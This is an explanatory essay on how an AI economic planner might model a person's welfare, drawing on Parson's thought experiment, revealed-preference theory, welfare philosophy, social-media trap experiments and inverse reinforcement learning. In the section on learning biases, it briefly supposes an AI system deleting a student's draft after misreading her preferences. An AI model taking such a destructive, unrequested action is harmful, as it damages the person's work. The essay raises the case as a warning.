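# How an AI economic planner could model a person's welfare

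## An AI planner and the model of welfare it would need

In economic planning, a central authority directs an economy by deciding what firms make or at what prices they trade. Twentieth-century planners were officials, and their systems mostly did badly. Interest in giving the job to computers has recently returned, as Samothrakis observed in *Artificial intelligence and modern planned economies* (2024). Much of the argument has been about production, such as how much steel to make, at which plant and by which method. A planner meant to benefit people also needs a model of each person's welfare, meaning how well life goes for that person.

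In *Max*, Parson (2020) worked through what an AI planner would have to do and found, near the end, that it would need a model of welfare. Parson, who teaches environmental law at the University of California, Los Angeles, named his imaginary planner Max. His paper is a thought experiment without software or data, and he calls its conclusions provisional.

The question he took up comes from an old dispute about socialism. Mises (1920), in *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth*, argued that a state which owned all the mines and machines would have no market in them, and so no prices with which to find the cheapest way to produce anything. Even if its officials knew exactly which goods people needed most, they could not weigh the labour, coal and iron a new railway would use against the transport costs it would save, because without money prices these things have no common unit.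 Oskar Lange's reply, as Parson summarises it, was that planners could set prices themselves and adjust them by trial and error until supply met demand. Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, shifted the argument to knowledge. When tin becomes scarce its price rises, and thousands of firms use less of it without knowing whether a mine has closed or somebody has found a new use for the metal. Hayek argued that no central board could collect all the local facts that such prices reflect. Lange's final reply, published in 1967, was that computers had made the calculation easy. Parson thinks neither side could have won, since each relied on a guess about future technology.

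Mises was willing to assume that planners know what people want, but Hayek was not. He wrote that economic theory starts from "a given system of preferences", which nobody is actually given, because only individuals know how much their various ends matter to them.

### Three forms of planner

Parson assumes that Max can solve any well-specified optimisation problem on the scale of a whole economy. He makes no such assumption about data, which he calls the weakest link. In his scheme, goods remain scarce, firms still exist, some people still work, and everyone still decides what to buy. He leaves consumption to consumers partly for the sake of liberty and partly because the planner needs a running record of what people prefer, and their free choices may be the only way to get one.

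He then compares three designs. Quantity Max works like an old planning ministry and sends every firm its inputs and its output quota. Perfect calculations would not make it work, because managers keep some discretion and private knowledge, which they can use to skimp on quality or siphon off supplies. Samothrakis gives the example of a bakery ordered to produce 100 loaves, which has a strong incentive to cut corners on the bread. When orders become more detailed, managers find more ingenious ways to cheat.

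Price Max sets all prices and lets firms respond to them. Managers can again earn profits by running their firms well, so much of the incentive problem goes away. But the planner now has to work out which resources exist, what else they could be used for, how firms can transform them and what consumers prefer, all of which a market would have revealed.

Pigovian Max, the design that Parson favours, lets buyers and sellers agree on a price and then adds a tax or subsidy. It is named after the economist A. C. Pigou, who analysed such taxes on externalities, which are a trade's costs and benefits to people outside it. If a sack of fertiliser sells for £20 and does £6 worth of damage to a river, the planner adds a £6 tax. It can also use taxes and subsidies to remove the excess profits that firms earn from market power. Trade stays voluntary, and the market still produces the information that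 Price Max would have to reconstruct.

That saving is smaller than it looks. When one party to a trade is badly informed, the initial price is poor evidence, so the planner still has to look into the details. People who know that an adjustment is coming may also bargain less hard or rig the initial price. Parson suggests checking some transactions against the prices that Price Max would have calculated, though this would give up part of the saving.

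### One household's preferences

A small example helps define the terms. Ana lives alone and comes home tired. She can order a pizza for £12 or cook the vegetables in her fridge, and most evenings she orders the pizza.

A preference ranks one option above another. Ana ordered pizza when she could have cooked, so an observer may infer that she prefers pizza. Economists call a preference inferred from choice a revealed preference. When a friend asks, Ana says she would rather cook. This is a stated preference, one reported in words, and it contradicts her revealed preference. A utility function assigns higher numbers to preferred options. Ana's orders can be represented by u(pizza) = 2 and u(cooking) = 1, and her answer by the same numbers reversed.

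Ana's life might go better with the pizza or with the cooking, and neither what she orders nor what she tells her friend settles which. A planner that considers adding £3 to the price of her pizza for her own sake has to judge which is better for her. If her orders are the better guide to her welfare, the charge takes away money or a pleasant evening and gives her nothing. But the charge might help her do what she already wants to do if her answer to her friend is the better guide.

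### Why markets can leave welfare undefined

A market seller doesn't have to decide what is good for Ana. Neither do economists who defend market outcomes, and Parson attributes this to two assumptions. The first is that people's market choices reliably reveal both their preferences and their well-being. The second is that an outcome only has to be Pareto optimal, meaning that no change could make one person better off without making someone else worse off. An economy in which one man owns nearly everything can meet this standard. Applying it doesn't require comparing one person's gain with another's loss, or measuring either.

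A planner with a narrow job might rely on the same assumptions. Suppose a buyer would pay up to £50 for a lamp and the seller would accept as little as £30. The trade creates a surplus of £20, which a planner could split evenly, or in the proportion the two would have reached on their own, without forming a view about either person's life. To correct for pollution, the planner would also have to estimate how much people mind the damage, but Parson thinks it could still manage without an explicit definition of social welfare.

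The shelter disappears once the planner treats people differently according to their circumstances, say by charging a poor buyer less. It then needs a rule for which outcomes are better overall, and Parson proposes a weighted sum:

W = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ

Here uᵢ is the welfare of person i, and wᵢ is the weight the planner gives that person, perhaps a larger one for those who are worst off. Parson would leave a few broad settings to democratic decision, including how strongly to favour the worse off and how much to count the future. The values of uᵢ have to come from somewhere else, and a utility function that only ranks options cannot supply them. If Ana's 2 and 1 are replaced with 200 and 1, her ranking stays the same, but her pizza adds 199 units to the total instead of one. The sum needs numbers that express how much better one option is than another, on a scale that means the same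 for Ana as for her neighbour. Mises objected in 1920 that judgements of value rank things but do not measure them, and more computing power does not answer that objection.

An ambitious planner might also intervene in a person's choices for that person's own good. Parson imagines a drinker who finds that the price of another glass has gone up. The increase would be added to any charge for harm to others, and the planner could put the proceeds toward the drinker's own health care or pension. To justify the increase, the planner must suppose that the choice does not serve the drinker's welfare. Parson regards such cases as obvious, and mentions addictive drugs and neglected retirement savings. He also grants that liberal states have done well by assuming the opposite, because it is generally safer to suppose that people know what they value than that someone else knows what is good for them.

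Existing commercial systems lack the model of welfare that this planner needs, despite all their data. They predict purchases, clicks and time spent on a page, which can be checked against what customers actually do. There is no comparable event for checking a prediction about welfare. A system could forecast every glass that the drinker will order without having any information about whether the last two did any good. Parson points out that some businesses make their money from impulse, distraction and weak will, where what people buy differs from what is good for them. He hopes at one point that the data behind recommendation engines may be enough for a planner, but adds that even brilliant prediction of what people consume would not show that anybody has the data to model their welfare.

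### What Parson asks of the model

Parson sets out in a few lines what the model of a person's welfare would have to be like. In paraphrase, his conditions are these:

1. It expresses a considered view of the person's interests and values, undistorted by unthinking habit or impulse.
2. Other parties have not manipulated it for their own advantage.
3. It takes account of how the person wants to be, even where present behaviour falls short of that.
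4. It strikes an appropriate balance between present and future, deals properly with uncertainty, and includes the welfare of other people and values outside the person's own life.
5. After all this, it is still the person's own vision of their welfare.

The planner may disregard what Ana does to correct for impulse, manipulation and lapsed intentions, but the requirement that the model remain hers limits how far it may go. Parson insists on that limit because prices are a form of power. Even if nobody forbids Ana the pizza, a system that controls every price she pays could push her towards somebody else's idea of a good life.

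The word "appropriate" in the fourth condition is ambiguous. If Ana cares little about her old age, an appropriate model could be one that reproduces her indifference or one that corrects it. Parson leans towards reproducing it. In his view, the planner need not predict what she will want in thirty years and only has to reflect how she now prefers to trade the present against the future. But those preferences may be a product of impulse, which the first condition requires the planner to remove. Parson gives no test for whether a model meets all five conditions.

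Parson says the planner could draw on the behavioural data that firms already hold, generalisations from other people and, with consent, medical or even neurological records. It could also ask Ana about her hopes, her regrets and her feelings about imaginary choices, and use her answers to refine the model over time. He suggests that a personal agent, an AI system that serves her alone, might ask these questions and pass on only what the planner needs.

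The planner doesn't need a complete model of a person's welfare because Parson limits the model to how economic transactions affect it. Other things count when a transaction affects them. Mises had noticed that someone who calculates the profit from a waterworks leaves out the beauty of the waterfall it would spoil, except for the lost tourist trade. Parson's planner would count that lost beauty as an external cost of the project. This limit is hard to maintain, and Parson doubts that he can. One of his own examples of a choice people regret is spending too little time on relationships, and much of that time involves no purchase.

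### Three theories of welfare

The planner would still need a theory of what welfare is. Philosophers usually sort such theories into three families, and the planner would need different data for each.

Hedonism holds that a life goes well to the extent that it contains pleasure and lacks pain. A hedonist planner would measure how good or bad Ana feels at each moment of the meal and the rest of the evening, multiply intensity by duration, and add up the results. Her order is weak evidence of this, since it shows at most what she expected to enjoy. Mood reports at intervals would be better evidence, and the neurological records that Parson mentions might one day be better still. The best-known objection to hedonism is Robert Nozick's thought experiment about a machine that gives its user any experience the user likes. Many people would refuse to plug in for life, apparently because they want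 to do things and know people, not only feel as if they do. A planner that tracked only feelings would have no reason to count this against the machine, and might subsidise it.

On a desire-satisfaction theory, a person's life goes well to the extent that they get what they want. The planner would have to find out what Ana wants, how strongly she wants it, and whether she gets it. Strictly speaking, her feelings do not matter. If she wants her brother to be safe abroad, his safety adds to her welfare even on a day when she has no news of him. Her choices and her answers to questions are both direct evidence of what she wants, which makes this theory the closest to ordinary economics. The theory is weakest when a desire rests on a mistake. Ana may want the pizza only because she does not know that it contains something she is allergic to. Many defenders of the theory therefore count only the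 desires a person would have if they were adequately informed and thinking clearly, and a planner cannot observe those directly.

Objective-list theories hold that certain things, such as health, knowledge, friendship and achievement, are good for a person whether or not that person enjoys or wants them. Some of these are easier to measure than enjoyment or desire, since a planner can check Ana's blood pressure without knowing what she thinks or feels, but friendship is harder. The difficulty is deciding who writes the list and sets the weights. A person could score well on every entry and care about none of them, and it would be odd to call the result her own vision of her welfare.

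Parson does not explicitly choose between these theories. He borrows from the objective list when he writes that some choices harm people "in a reasonably objective sense". But his conditions as a whole fit best with a desire theory that counts desires after reflection, because they appeal to considered values and to how a person wants to be. On this reading, Ana's orders matter to the planner as evidence of what she wants, and how good that evidence is depends on how closely her choices match her desires.

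## Revealed preference and what choices fail to show

Some economists have tried to work from choices alone, without appealing to desires. Paul Samuelson began the attempt in 1938, when he proposed to rebuild the theory of demand on revealed preferences. His reason was that economists can observe what a shopper buys and at what prices, but not the shopper's utility.

For this to work, a person's purchases must not contradict each other. Samuelson's condition, which economists now call the weak axiom of revealed preference, rules out the simplest contradiction: a person who chooses x when y is available never chooses y when x is available. To put it in terms of prices, suppose that Ana buys basket x at prices p and a different basket y at prices q. Then:

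if p·y ≤ p·x, then q·x > q·y

Here p·y is the cost of basket y at prices p. If she could have afforded y on the day she bought x, x must have been too expensive on the day she bought y.

The same test applies to suppers. This table shows what Ana and a neighbour choose from every menu with at least two of three options.

| Menu | Ana chooses | Her neighbour chooses |
|---|---|---|
| pizza, soup | pizza | pizza |
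| soup, cooking | soup | soup |
| pizza, cooking | pizza | pizza |
| pizza, soup, cooking | pizza | soup |

Ana satisfies the axiom, while her neighbour violates it by taking pizza over soup in the first row and soup over pizza in the last. His choices from pairs form a consistent ranking, but it doesn't predict what he takes from the full menu.

*Disentangling Revealed Preference From Rationalization by a Preference* (Schenone, 2024) restates the classic result that, when an observer has a choice from every possible menu, the choices satisfy the weak axiom of revealed preference exactly when some complete and transitive ranking would produce them. A complete ranking compares every pair of options, and a transitive one that puts pizza above soup and soup above cooking also puts pizza above cooking. Real shopping records cover only some menus, so showing that they fit such a ranking takes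 a stricter test, which also rules out contradictions across a chain of several purchases. Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that any finite record that passes this test fits some utility function.

The test shows only that some ranking fits a person's choices, and that ranking need not reflect what they like or what is good for them. A diner who always ordered whichever dish came first in the alphabet would pass, and so would a man who always picked whatever was worst for him. Ana's choices fit the ranking pizza, soup, cooking, which may be the order in which she likes them or just the order from least to most effort. In general, many combinations of preferences and errors would produce the same behaviour.

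### From choice to welfare

A planner that wants to read Ana's welfare from her orders has to make an argument with four premises:

1. Ana chose x over y.
2. Since she chose x over y, she preferred x.
3. Her preference rested on true beliefs about x and y.
4. What she prefers, given true beliefs, is better for her.

If all four hold, x was better for her than y. Each can fail while the others hold.

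The first is harder to observe than it looks, because a sales record shows what was on offer and not what the customer noticed. Suppose the delivery app lists soup at the bottom of a long page and Ana never scrolls that far. Her pizza order then doesn't show that she prefers pizza to soup, even though soup was available. Her neighbour may likewise have overlooked the pizza on the longer menu, in which case his last choice fits the same ranking as the other three. An observer can't tell from his order whether he saw it.

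Amartya Sen challenged the second premise in *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993) with an example about manners. A dinner guest takes nothing from a fruit basket with one apple left, though he would have taken an apple if there had been two. This breaks the weak axiom, since he picks nothing over an apple from the smaller menu and an apple over nothing from the larger. He would like an apple both times, but he deliberately leaves the last one because he doesn't want to be the person who takes it. An observer who concluded that he prefers going without fruit would be wrong.

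Schenone retells a similar, older example from the decision theorists R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa. A diner offered chicken or steak tartare orders the chicken. When the restaurant also offers frog legs, he orders the steak tartare, because a kitchen that serves frog legs can probably handle raw beef. The extra dish changes what he believes about the kitchen, unlike the extra apple, which changes what taking one means to the other guests.

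Defenders of the axiom can describe the options more finely. If the record lists "taking the last apple" and "taking one of two apples" as different acts, the guest's choices are consistent. But if any detail of a situation can count as part of the option, no behaviour can violate the axiom, and satisfying it means nothing. For the axiom to be a meaningful test, somebody has to decide which details count, and here that requires knowledge of table manners, which a list of choices doesn't supply.

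### Choosing on false beliefs

Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin stressed in *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis* (2007) that people can choose wrongly by their own standards, so a choice is no direct guide to welfare. What a choice shows about someone's wants depends partly on what they thought they were getting. If Ana unknowingly orders a pizza she is allergic to, her order is good evidence that she wanted a safe pizza, but no evidence that she wanted the one she ordered.

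People can judge most products by using them. Food is different because consumers often cannot detect the features that matter for health before, during or after eating it, and diet-related diseases develop slowly, from many causes at once (Masters, Finaret and Block 2022, *The economics of malnutrition*). Economists call a product a credence good if the buyer still cannot judge its value after consuming it. A thousand purchases of a credence good contain no more information about its effects than one, so even a long and perfectly consistent record is not evidence that the product benefits the buyer.

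New information sometimes changes what people buy. In 2005 the official American dietary guidelines added evidence that whole grains are good for health, and demand for whole-grain products rose, though only among people with higher incomes. Some of those buyers presumably had not known this before, but people who did not change their purchases were not necessarily uninformed. An unhealthy basket is weak evidence of a false belief because, as Masters and colleagues note, taste, convenience and cultural identity also drive what people eat, even when they know the health effects.

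People can also be wrong about how they would feel if they lived differently. *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues, 2020) reports a randomised experiment that tested this with Facebook users. One group deactivated their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 American midterm elections. Compared with people who kept their accounts, they spent more time with family and friends and more time watching television alone. They knew less about the news, held less polarised political views and reported higher well-being. After the experiment, they used Facebook much less and put a lower money value on access to it.

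That last result matters most here. If people gave the lower figure because they had learned what life without Facebook is like, the higher one rested on a mistaken forecast, and a planner that relied on it would overestimate how much good Facebook does. Allcott and colleagues suggest that traditional measures may overstate the benefit. But four weeks away may also have changed what people wanted, by breaking a habit or letting online friendships lapse, in which case both figures could have been accurate when people gave them. The rise in reported well-being does not settle which figure a planner should use. A hedonist would give it more weight than a desire theorist, who would ask whether people got what they wanted, including the news they missed.

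### Acting against one's own interest

Suppose Ana notices every option, understands them all and orders exactly what she prefers. What she prefers may still not be what is good for her, because people care about more than their own lives. In *Rational Fools* (1977), Sen distinguished two ways of caring about others. If hearing about torture makes you miserable and you try to stop it, you act out of sympathy, and success makes your own life better. If hearing about it leaves your own life no worse, but you think torture is wrong and are ready to do something about it, you act out of commitment. A person acting out of commitment may knowingly choose an option that is worse for them than another available one.

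Suppose Ana spends her Saturdays campaigning to protect a river she will never visit, though she knows she would have a nicer day at home. The four premises together imply that campaigning makes her life go better than resting would, which she denies. If campaigning must be better for her because she wanted it more, then nobody can ever knowingly sacrifice their own welfare, and even a firefighter who dies to save a stranger benefits from doing so.

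A planner should respect the campaign but not count it as a benefit to Ana. Parson's conditions make this awkward because he wants the model of each person's welfare to include both the welfare of other people and values outside the person's own life, and the planner then adds the models together.

### Counting one person's welfare twice

Adding up preferences that include concern for other people can change which policy the planner chooses. Suppose Ana cares about her brother's welfare half as much as her own, while he cares only about himself. The planner can give ten units of welfare to him or twelve to her. Giving twelve to Ana produces more welfare, but the sum of preferences favors her brother by fifteen to twelve, because his ten units also count as five in Ana's preferences.

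| | Ten units to her brother | Twelve units to Ana |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's own welfare | 0 | 12 |
| Her brother's own welfare | 10 | 0 |
| **Sum of own welfare** | **10** | **12** |
| Ana's preference score | 5 | 12 |
| Her brother's preference score | 10 | 0 |
| **Sum of preference scores** | **15** | **12** |

If the planner sums each person's own welfare, Ana gets the twelve units. If it sums how far each outcome satisfies people's preferences, her brother gets the ten, because his gain counts once in his own score and again, at half weight, in hers. Where a is her own welfare and b is his, the second total is (a + ½b) + b, or a + 1.5b, so the planner values a unit for him one and a half times as much as a unit for her.

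A man with ten sisters who each gave his welfare half the weight of their own would count six times as much as a man with none, so the planner would send resources away from lonely people and toward people who already have plenty of love. If Ana instead hated her brother and counted his welfare against her own at half weight, his welfare would count half as much as a stranger's.

*What is the general Welfare?* (Manski, 2025) quotes opposing views on whether to count preferences about other people. Marc Fleurbaey reports that economists and political philosophers usually leave them out, so that what people receive does not depend on the "contingent distribution of benevolent and malevolent feelings". Ernst Fehr and Gary Charness reply that many people do care about others or about equality, and that a discipline that claims to respect preferences shouldn't ignore these. Manski's view is closer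 to Fehr and Charness's, and he wants economists to model the actual variety of people's preferences.

Sen's distinction helps to decide whether to count the five units. If Ana feels better when her brother does well, they are part of how her life goes and belong in the total. If she cares about him without feeling any better, they don't belong, and including them counts his gain twice. Her behaviour may not distinguish the two cases, since she might send him the same money in both.

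Purchases may not reveal other concerns. Manski shows that people who care about equality choose exactly as selfish people do under certain conditions, mainly that this concern is separate from their private interests and that no individual's choices noticeably affect the overall distribution. Someone who would gladly vote for higher taxes on herself, for example, still buys the cheaper kettle. One way to respect such views without double counting would be to keep them out of the individual scores and let people express them when deciding how much weight the worse off should get. Parson already leaves that decision to democracy.

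### Products that people use and wish away

Choices can also mislead a planner even when all four premises hold. Ana may be right that using a product is better for her than going without it, yet still be worse off because the product exists. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2024) calls this a product market trap.

Suppose Ana's life has a value of zero in a world without TikTok. If all her friends use it and she stays off, she misses jokes and plans, and her score is −10. If she joins, her score is −4. Joining makes her six units better off than staying off, and this is the gain that standard measures of consumer benefit capture. But she is four units worse off than if nobody had the app, and this can happen without any false belief or weakness of will on her part.

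To find out whether such traps exist, Bursztyn and colleagues ran experiments in 2023 with American college students, including 371 TikTok users and 235 Instagram users in the main samples. Users first stated the payment they would need to deactivate their own account for four weeks while everyone else stayed on. They then stated the payment they would need if the researchers had also asked all other participating students at their university to deactivate. Finally, they valued having every participating account on campus deactivated, including their own, and this time they could offer to pay for it.

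The students had a reason to answer honestly. A computer would draw an offer, and a student would receive it only if it was at least as high as the minimum they had accepted. Someone who exaggerated could lose an offer they would have liked to take.

| Average value among users | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Quitting alone | $55 | $47 |
| Quitting when others have been asked to quit | $39 | $37 |
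| Everyone on campus quitting | −$24 | −$6 |
| Share of users with a negative value for the last | 60% | 46% |

The minus signs mean that the average user would pay to have the whole campus leave the platform. Bursztyn and colleagues repeated the experiment with map apps, where friends' use should matter little, and users placed a large positive value on those apps at every stage. The negative figures are therefore unlikely to come from the questions themselves or from a general dislike of technology companies.

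The averages hide wide disagreement. The median Instagram user valued keeping the app on campus at $10, so the negative average comes from a minority who dislike it strongly. *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026), by the same team, reports answers to a simpler question, whether students would prefer to live in a world without the platform. Among TikTok users, 33 per cent said yes, far fewer than the 60 per cent with a negative money value. Among Instagram users, 57 per cent said yes, which is more than the share with a negative money value. Both methods show that a large group of users wish the product were gone, but they give different estimates of the group's size.

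Another reason for caution is that many users refused to take part in the deactivation study, and those who refused on Instagram were less hostile to the app (39 per cent of them would prefer a world without it). The campus deactivation also never happened, because it required recruiting two-thirds of the students at a university and the researchers never came close enough. But participants in the Instagram experiment had put the chance of it happening at about 45 per cent, and those who thought it more likely gave more negative values, which is evidence against the result coming from people not taking the question seriously.

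Users who wished the platform did not exist most often said they stayed for fear of missing out. The second row of the table suggests that an agreement to leave together would not hold, because about 70 per cent of users still wanted money to give up their own accounts even when their classmates were leaving. Each user may therefore prefer to stay even if all of them would prefer that everyone left.

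A planner changes prices for everybody at once, whereas ordinary purchases show what a person would pay to have a product while other people keep it. To decide whether to tax the product, the planner needs to know what the person would pay for a world with fewer users. Data on individuals who quit can mislead even about the value of substitutes. *Measuring Markets for Network Goods* (Bursztyn, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on a proposed American ban on TikTok. People valued other social apps substantially more when everyone was to leave TikTok than when they alone were to leave.

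Firms can exploit the difference too. Bursztyn and colleagues mention the green bubbles that mark messages from other phones on an iPhone. If teenagers are ashamed of the green bubbles, Apple may sell more iPhones without improving them. A planner that measured welfare by sales would reward a company for making life worse for everyone else.

### The case for trusting choices

Choices are still useful evidence in general. Ana knows things about her own life that no observer does, much as Hayek's factory managers knew things that no central board could collect. She knows that the vegetables in her fridge have gone soft and that she slept badly. If she tells a friend she would rather cook and then orders pizza, an observer who doesn't know these facts may attribute the order to present bias, the extra pull of immediate costs and pleasures. Her order also has consequences that her remark to the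 friend did not, because she has to pay for the pizza and eat it.

The trap experiments themselves depend on choices. Bursztyn and colleagues offered students a choice that the market never offers and attached money to it, rather than asking them to rate their lives and overruling them when the ratings looked low. Only 5 per cent of respondents said they would prefer a world without map apps. For many goods, a planner can probably infer that people benefit from what they use, and if it never made that inference, it would lose its best source of information.

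In *The Case for Mindless Economics* (2008), Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer argue that economics needs no notion of welfare beyond choice. In their view, an economist who writes that a policy improves someone's welfare means only that the person would choose it, not that it would make them happier or their life better. Psychological evidence that people's choices make them miserable therefore doesn't refute anything in economics. They think helping people choose better is a therapist's job, while economists explain how institutions work given the choices people make.

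This is a coherent account of what economists do, and it protects people like Ana from experts who think they know better. It also makes her Saturdays by the river count as welfare by definition. The position fits badly with Parson's more ambitious planner. A planner that accepted it could still tax fertiliser for the damage to the river, because other people would pay to avoid that damage. But it could not raise the price of a drinker's next glass for his own good, because whatever he chooses serves his welfare by definition. A planner that raises the price anyway has taken on the therapist's job and needs another way to tell whether the drinker is better off.

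## Why behaviour alone cannot separate wants from errors

A planner might hope to learn both what the drinker wants and where he goes wrong by watching him for long enough. Inverse reinforcement learning, a technique from computer science, seems suited to the job. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each situation, and a computer searches for behaviour that earns a high total. The inverse version starts with somebody's behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) describes it as a rough counterpart of revealed preference.

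Engineers often use the technique just to copy an expert, such as a good driver. In that case, a wrong reward function does no harm as long as the copy drives well. But a planner needs the reward function itself, because it has to judge situations the person has never faced, such as next year's prices.

The inference depends on an assumption about how people choose. A program that assumed perfect choice would have to conclude, from a single home-cooked supper, that Ana likes cooking exactly as much as pizza. Most programs assume instead that people choose better options more often. The usual formula, called softmax, gives the probability of choosing option x as

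P(x) = e^(α·u(x)) / Σ e^(α·u(y))

Here u(x) is the reward from x, the sum runs over every option y on the menu, and α measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At α = 0 the person chooses at random, and as α grows they make fewer mistakes. If pizza is worth 2 to Ana and cooking 1, she orders pizza on 73 per cent of evenings when α is 1 and on 95 per cent when α is 3.

A program runs the formula backwards to infer rewards from choices. If Ana orders pizza 73 per cent of the time, then α multiplied by the difference between the two rewards is 1. A strong preference with careless choosing (a low α) and a weak preference with careful choosing (a high α) fit this equally well. Parson's weighted sum requires the size of the difference, which Ana's choices alone don't determine.

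Softmax also treats mistakes as random. Random mistakes average out as the record gets longer, but mistakes that a person keeps repeating do not. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) give the example of someone who smokes every day, wants to quit and regrets each cigarette. A program that used softmax would count each cigarette as further evidence that this person likes smoking.

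### One behaviour, many explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked whether a program could work out people's errors and their wants together, without assuming anything about either. They describe a person in two parts. The reward function R represents what the person wants. The decision procedure p is the process, errors included, that turns those wants into behaviour. The result is a policy π, a complete list of what the person does in every situation:

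p(R) = π

If the observer already knows the person's whole policy π, including what the person would do in situations that never arise, more observation adds nothing. The only task left is to split π into p and R.

Their theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some decision procedure turns that reward function into that policy. The proof takes one line, because a procedure that produces the policy whatever reward function it receives meets the condition. The problem resembles being told that two numbers multiply to 12 and having to identify them. They could be 3 and 4 or −3 and −4, and for any first number except zero there is a second that works.

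Take a man who eats cake every night. At least three accounts fit him perfectly.

| Account | Reward for cake | Reward for no cake | Decision procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational cake lover | 1 | 0 | Take the option with the highest reward |
| Perverse cake hater | −1 | 0 | Take the option with the lowest reward |
| Creature of routine | 0 | 0 | Eat cake, whatever the rewards |

Observing him in new situations doesn't show which account is right. Suppose he skips the cake when it costs £10. The lover's reward function then assigns 1 to skipping cake at that price, the hater's assigns −1, and the routine includes an exception for expensive cake. All three accounts can be extended in this way to match everything he would ever do.

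A planner that believed the first account would make cake cheap, and one that believed the second would try to keep cake away from him. If the third were true, nothing the planner did would matter to him. Armstrong and Mindermann use a result from Tom Everitt and colleagues to show how bad a wrong guess could be. Whatever an AI system does on this person's behalf, some reward function that fits his behaviour makes the loss at least half the worst possible loss.

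Inverse reinforcement learning has another ambiguity, which is easier to fix. Even when a person chooses almost perfectly, infinitely many reward functions fit their choices, partly because a bonus today can offset a penalty tomorrow. Rolland, Viano and colleagues showed in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) that observing two such people with the same wants in different environments can sometimes identify the reward function, apart from a constant. They also found that this fails if part of the situation, such as the weather, changes regardless of what anyone does. When the decision procedure is also unknown, new environments need not help at all.

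### Why the simplest account is no help

Infinitely many theories fit any set of data, so scientists usually prefer simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this doesn't work here. They measure the complexity of an account by the length of the shortest computer program that writes it out. Any account of the cake eater must contain enough information to generate his behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest description of that behaviour. The three accounts in the table are barely longer than that description, because each adds only a line or two to it, such as an instruction to reward whatever he does.

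A sensible account needs more detail. It might describe a man who enjoys cake, wants to stay healthy and gives in when he is tired, and it would have to specify how strongly each of these affects him. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with anchoring, in which an irrelevant number influences what people think something is worth. In a 2004 study by Dan Ariely and colleagues, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of somebody's errors would have to include such differences.

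The claim that sensible accounts are complex is less secure than the theorem. Armstrong and Mindermann offer it as a conjecture, and they admit that a perverse programmer could design a language in which the sensible account is one character long. But they have another argument that doesn't rely on the conjecture. If we reverse every reward in the sensible account and make the decision procedure pursue the opposite of what it receives, the two reversals cancel out. The behaviour stays the same, and the new program is hardly longer than the old one. So we can't use simplicity to distinguish what a man wants from its opposite. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't solve the problem.

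### Assumptions that make inference possible

Behaviour is still informative. Someone who assumes that people usually get what they want in simple, familiar situations can rule out the perverse cake hater. Armstrong and Mindermann call such premises normative assumptions, because they concern what counts as acting reasonably, and observation alone can't establish them. The theorem applies to human observers too, yet friends often agree about what somebody wants and when he has made a mistake, so people must rely on these assumptions all the time. Economists write them down as rules for discarding suspect choices. Questioning the person also requires a normative assumption, because an answer is behaviour too, and the questioner has to assume something about how accurate it is.

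Neurological records would help more, and Parson's planner might have them. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, holding a strong hand, calling Bob's bet in poker. She may want his money and judge from her cards that she will win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and judge from his confident manner that he has the better hand. Her move is the same either way. If her mind were a computer program with a step labelled "estimate from cards", an observer could read it and find out which explanation is right. Brains have no such labels, so the observer would need a further assumption about what each process in Alice's brain means.

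Evans and colleagues built a program with explicit assumptions about error. It allows for random noise, false beliefs and the pull of whatever is close at hand, but not for perversity. The person it observes is an imaginary walker on a small map, looking for somewhere to eat. The program considers many possible walkers, each with their own tastes, beliefs, noise level and weakness for temptation. It then weighs them all together by Bayes' rule:

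P(walker | path) ∝ P(path | walker) × P(walker)

A description of the walker is more probable if it was plausible beforehand and if such a person would have been likely to take the observed path.

One walker takes the shortest route towards a vegetarian café but goes into a doughnut shop on the way. He could have reached another branch of the same doughnut shop sooner, so he probably didn't set out for doughnuts. The program explains his behaviour either as very noisy or as that of a man who slightly prefers the café and didn't foresee the temptation. Another walker takes a longer route to the café, which suggests that she did foresee the temptation. If the program isn't given her beliefs, its possible explanations also include that she was heading for a noodle shop and didn't know it was closed.

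The program then analysed three walks by one person, two ending at the doughnut shop and one at the café. It gave a 59 per cent probability that the person preferred the café, although counting visits would suggest a preference for doughnuts. Of 50 people who saw the same walks, 54 per cent chose the café as the person's preference.

That agreement is weak evidence. The margin of error on the human figure was 7 points, so people may have been evenly split. The walker was also imaginary, so nobody could compare either answer with what he really wanted. At most, the test shows that the program and the human judges made similar assumptions about temptation. Evans and colleagues say that the field needs a better standard than human opinion.

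### Learning the errors from data

A programmer who lists the possible errors may leave out the one that matters. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month early but misses the deadline because she wrongly expected it to take two weeks. A program that only knew about temptation might infer that she enjoys writing through the night, and an AI system trying to help her might then delete her draft so that she could write it again.

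Shah and colleagues tried to learn the decision procedure from data instead. They simulated twelve kinds of chooser, some short-sighted or overconfident, moving around small grids in search of rewards. A neural network learned how each kind turned rewards into movements and then inferred the rewards. The researchers knew the true rewards, so they could calculate what share of the maximum reward someone would collect by acting on the inferred ones.

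| Starting assumption | Average share of possible reward |
|---|---|
| Choosers are perfect | 67% |
| Choosers follow softmax | 80% |
| Their wants are known in some tasks | 90% |
| They are close to perfect, with errors learned from data | 86% |
| None, with wants and errors learned together | 3% |

The program in the last row earned almost nothing, but it predicted movements best. For perfect choosers on new grids, it predicted 72 per cent of movements correctly, against 64 per cent for the version that started from near-perfection. This supports Parson's warning not to mistake good prediction for a model of welfare.

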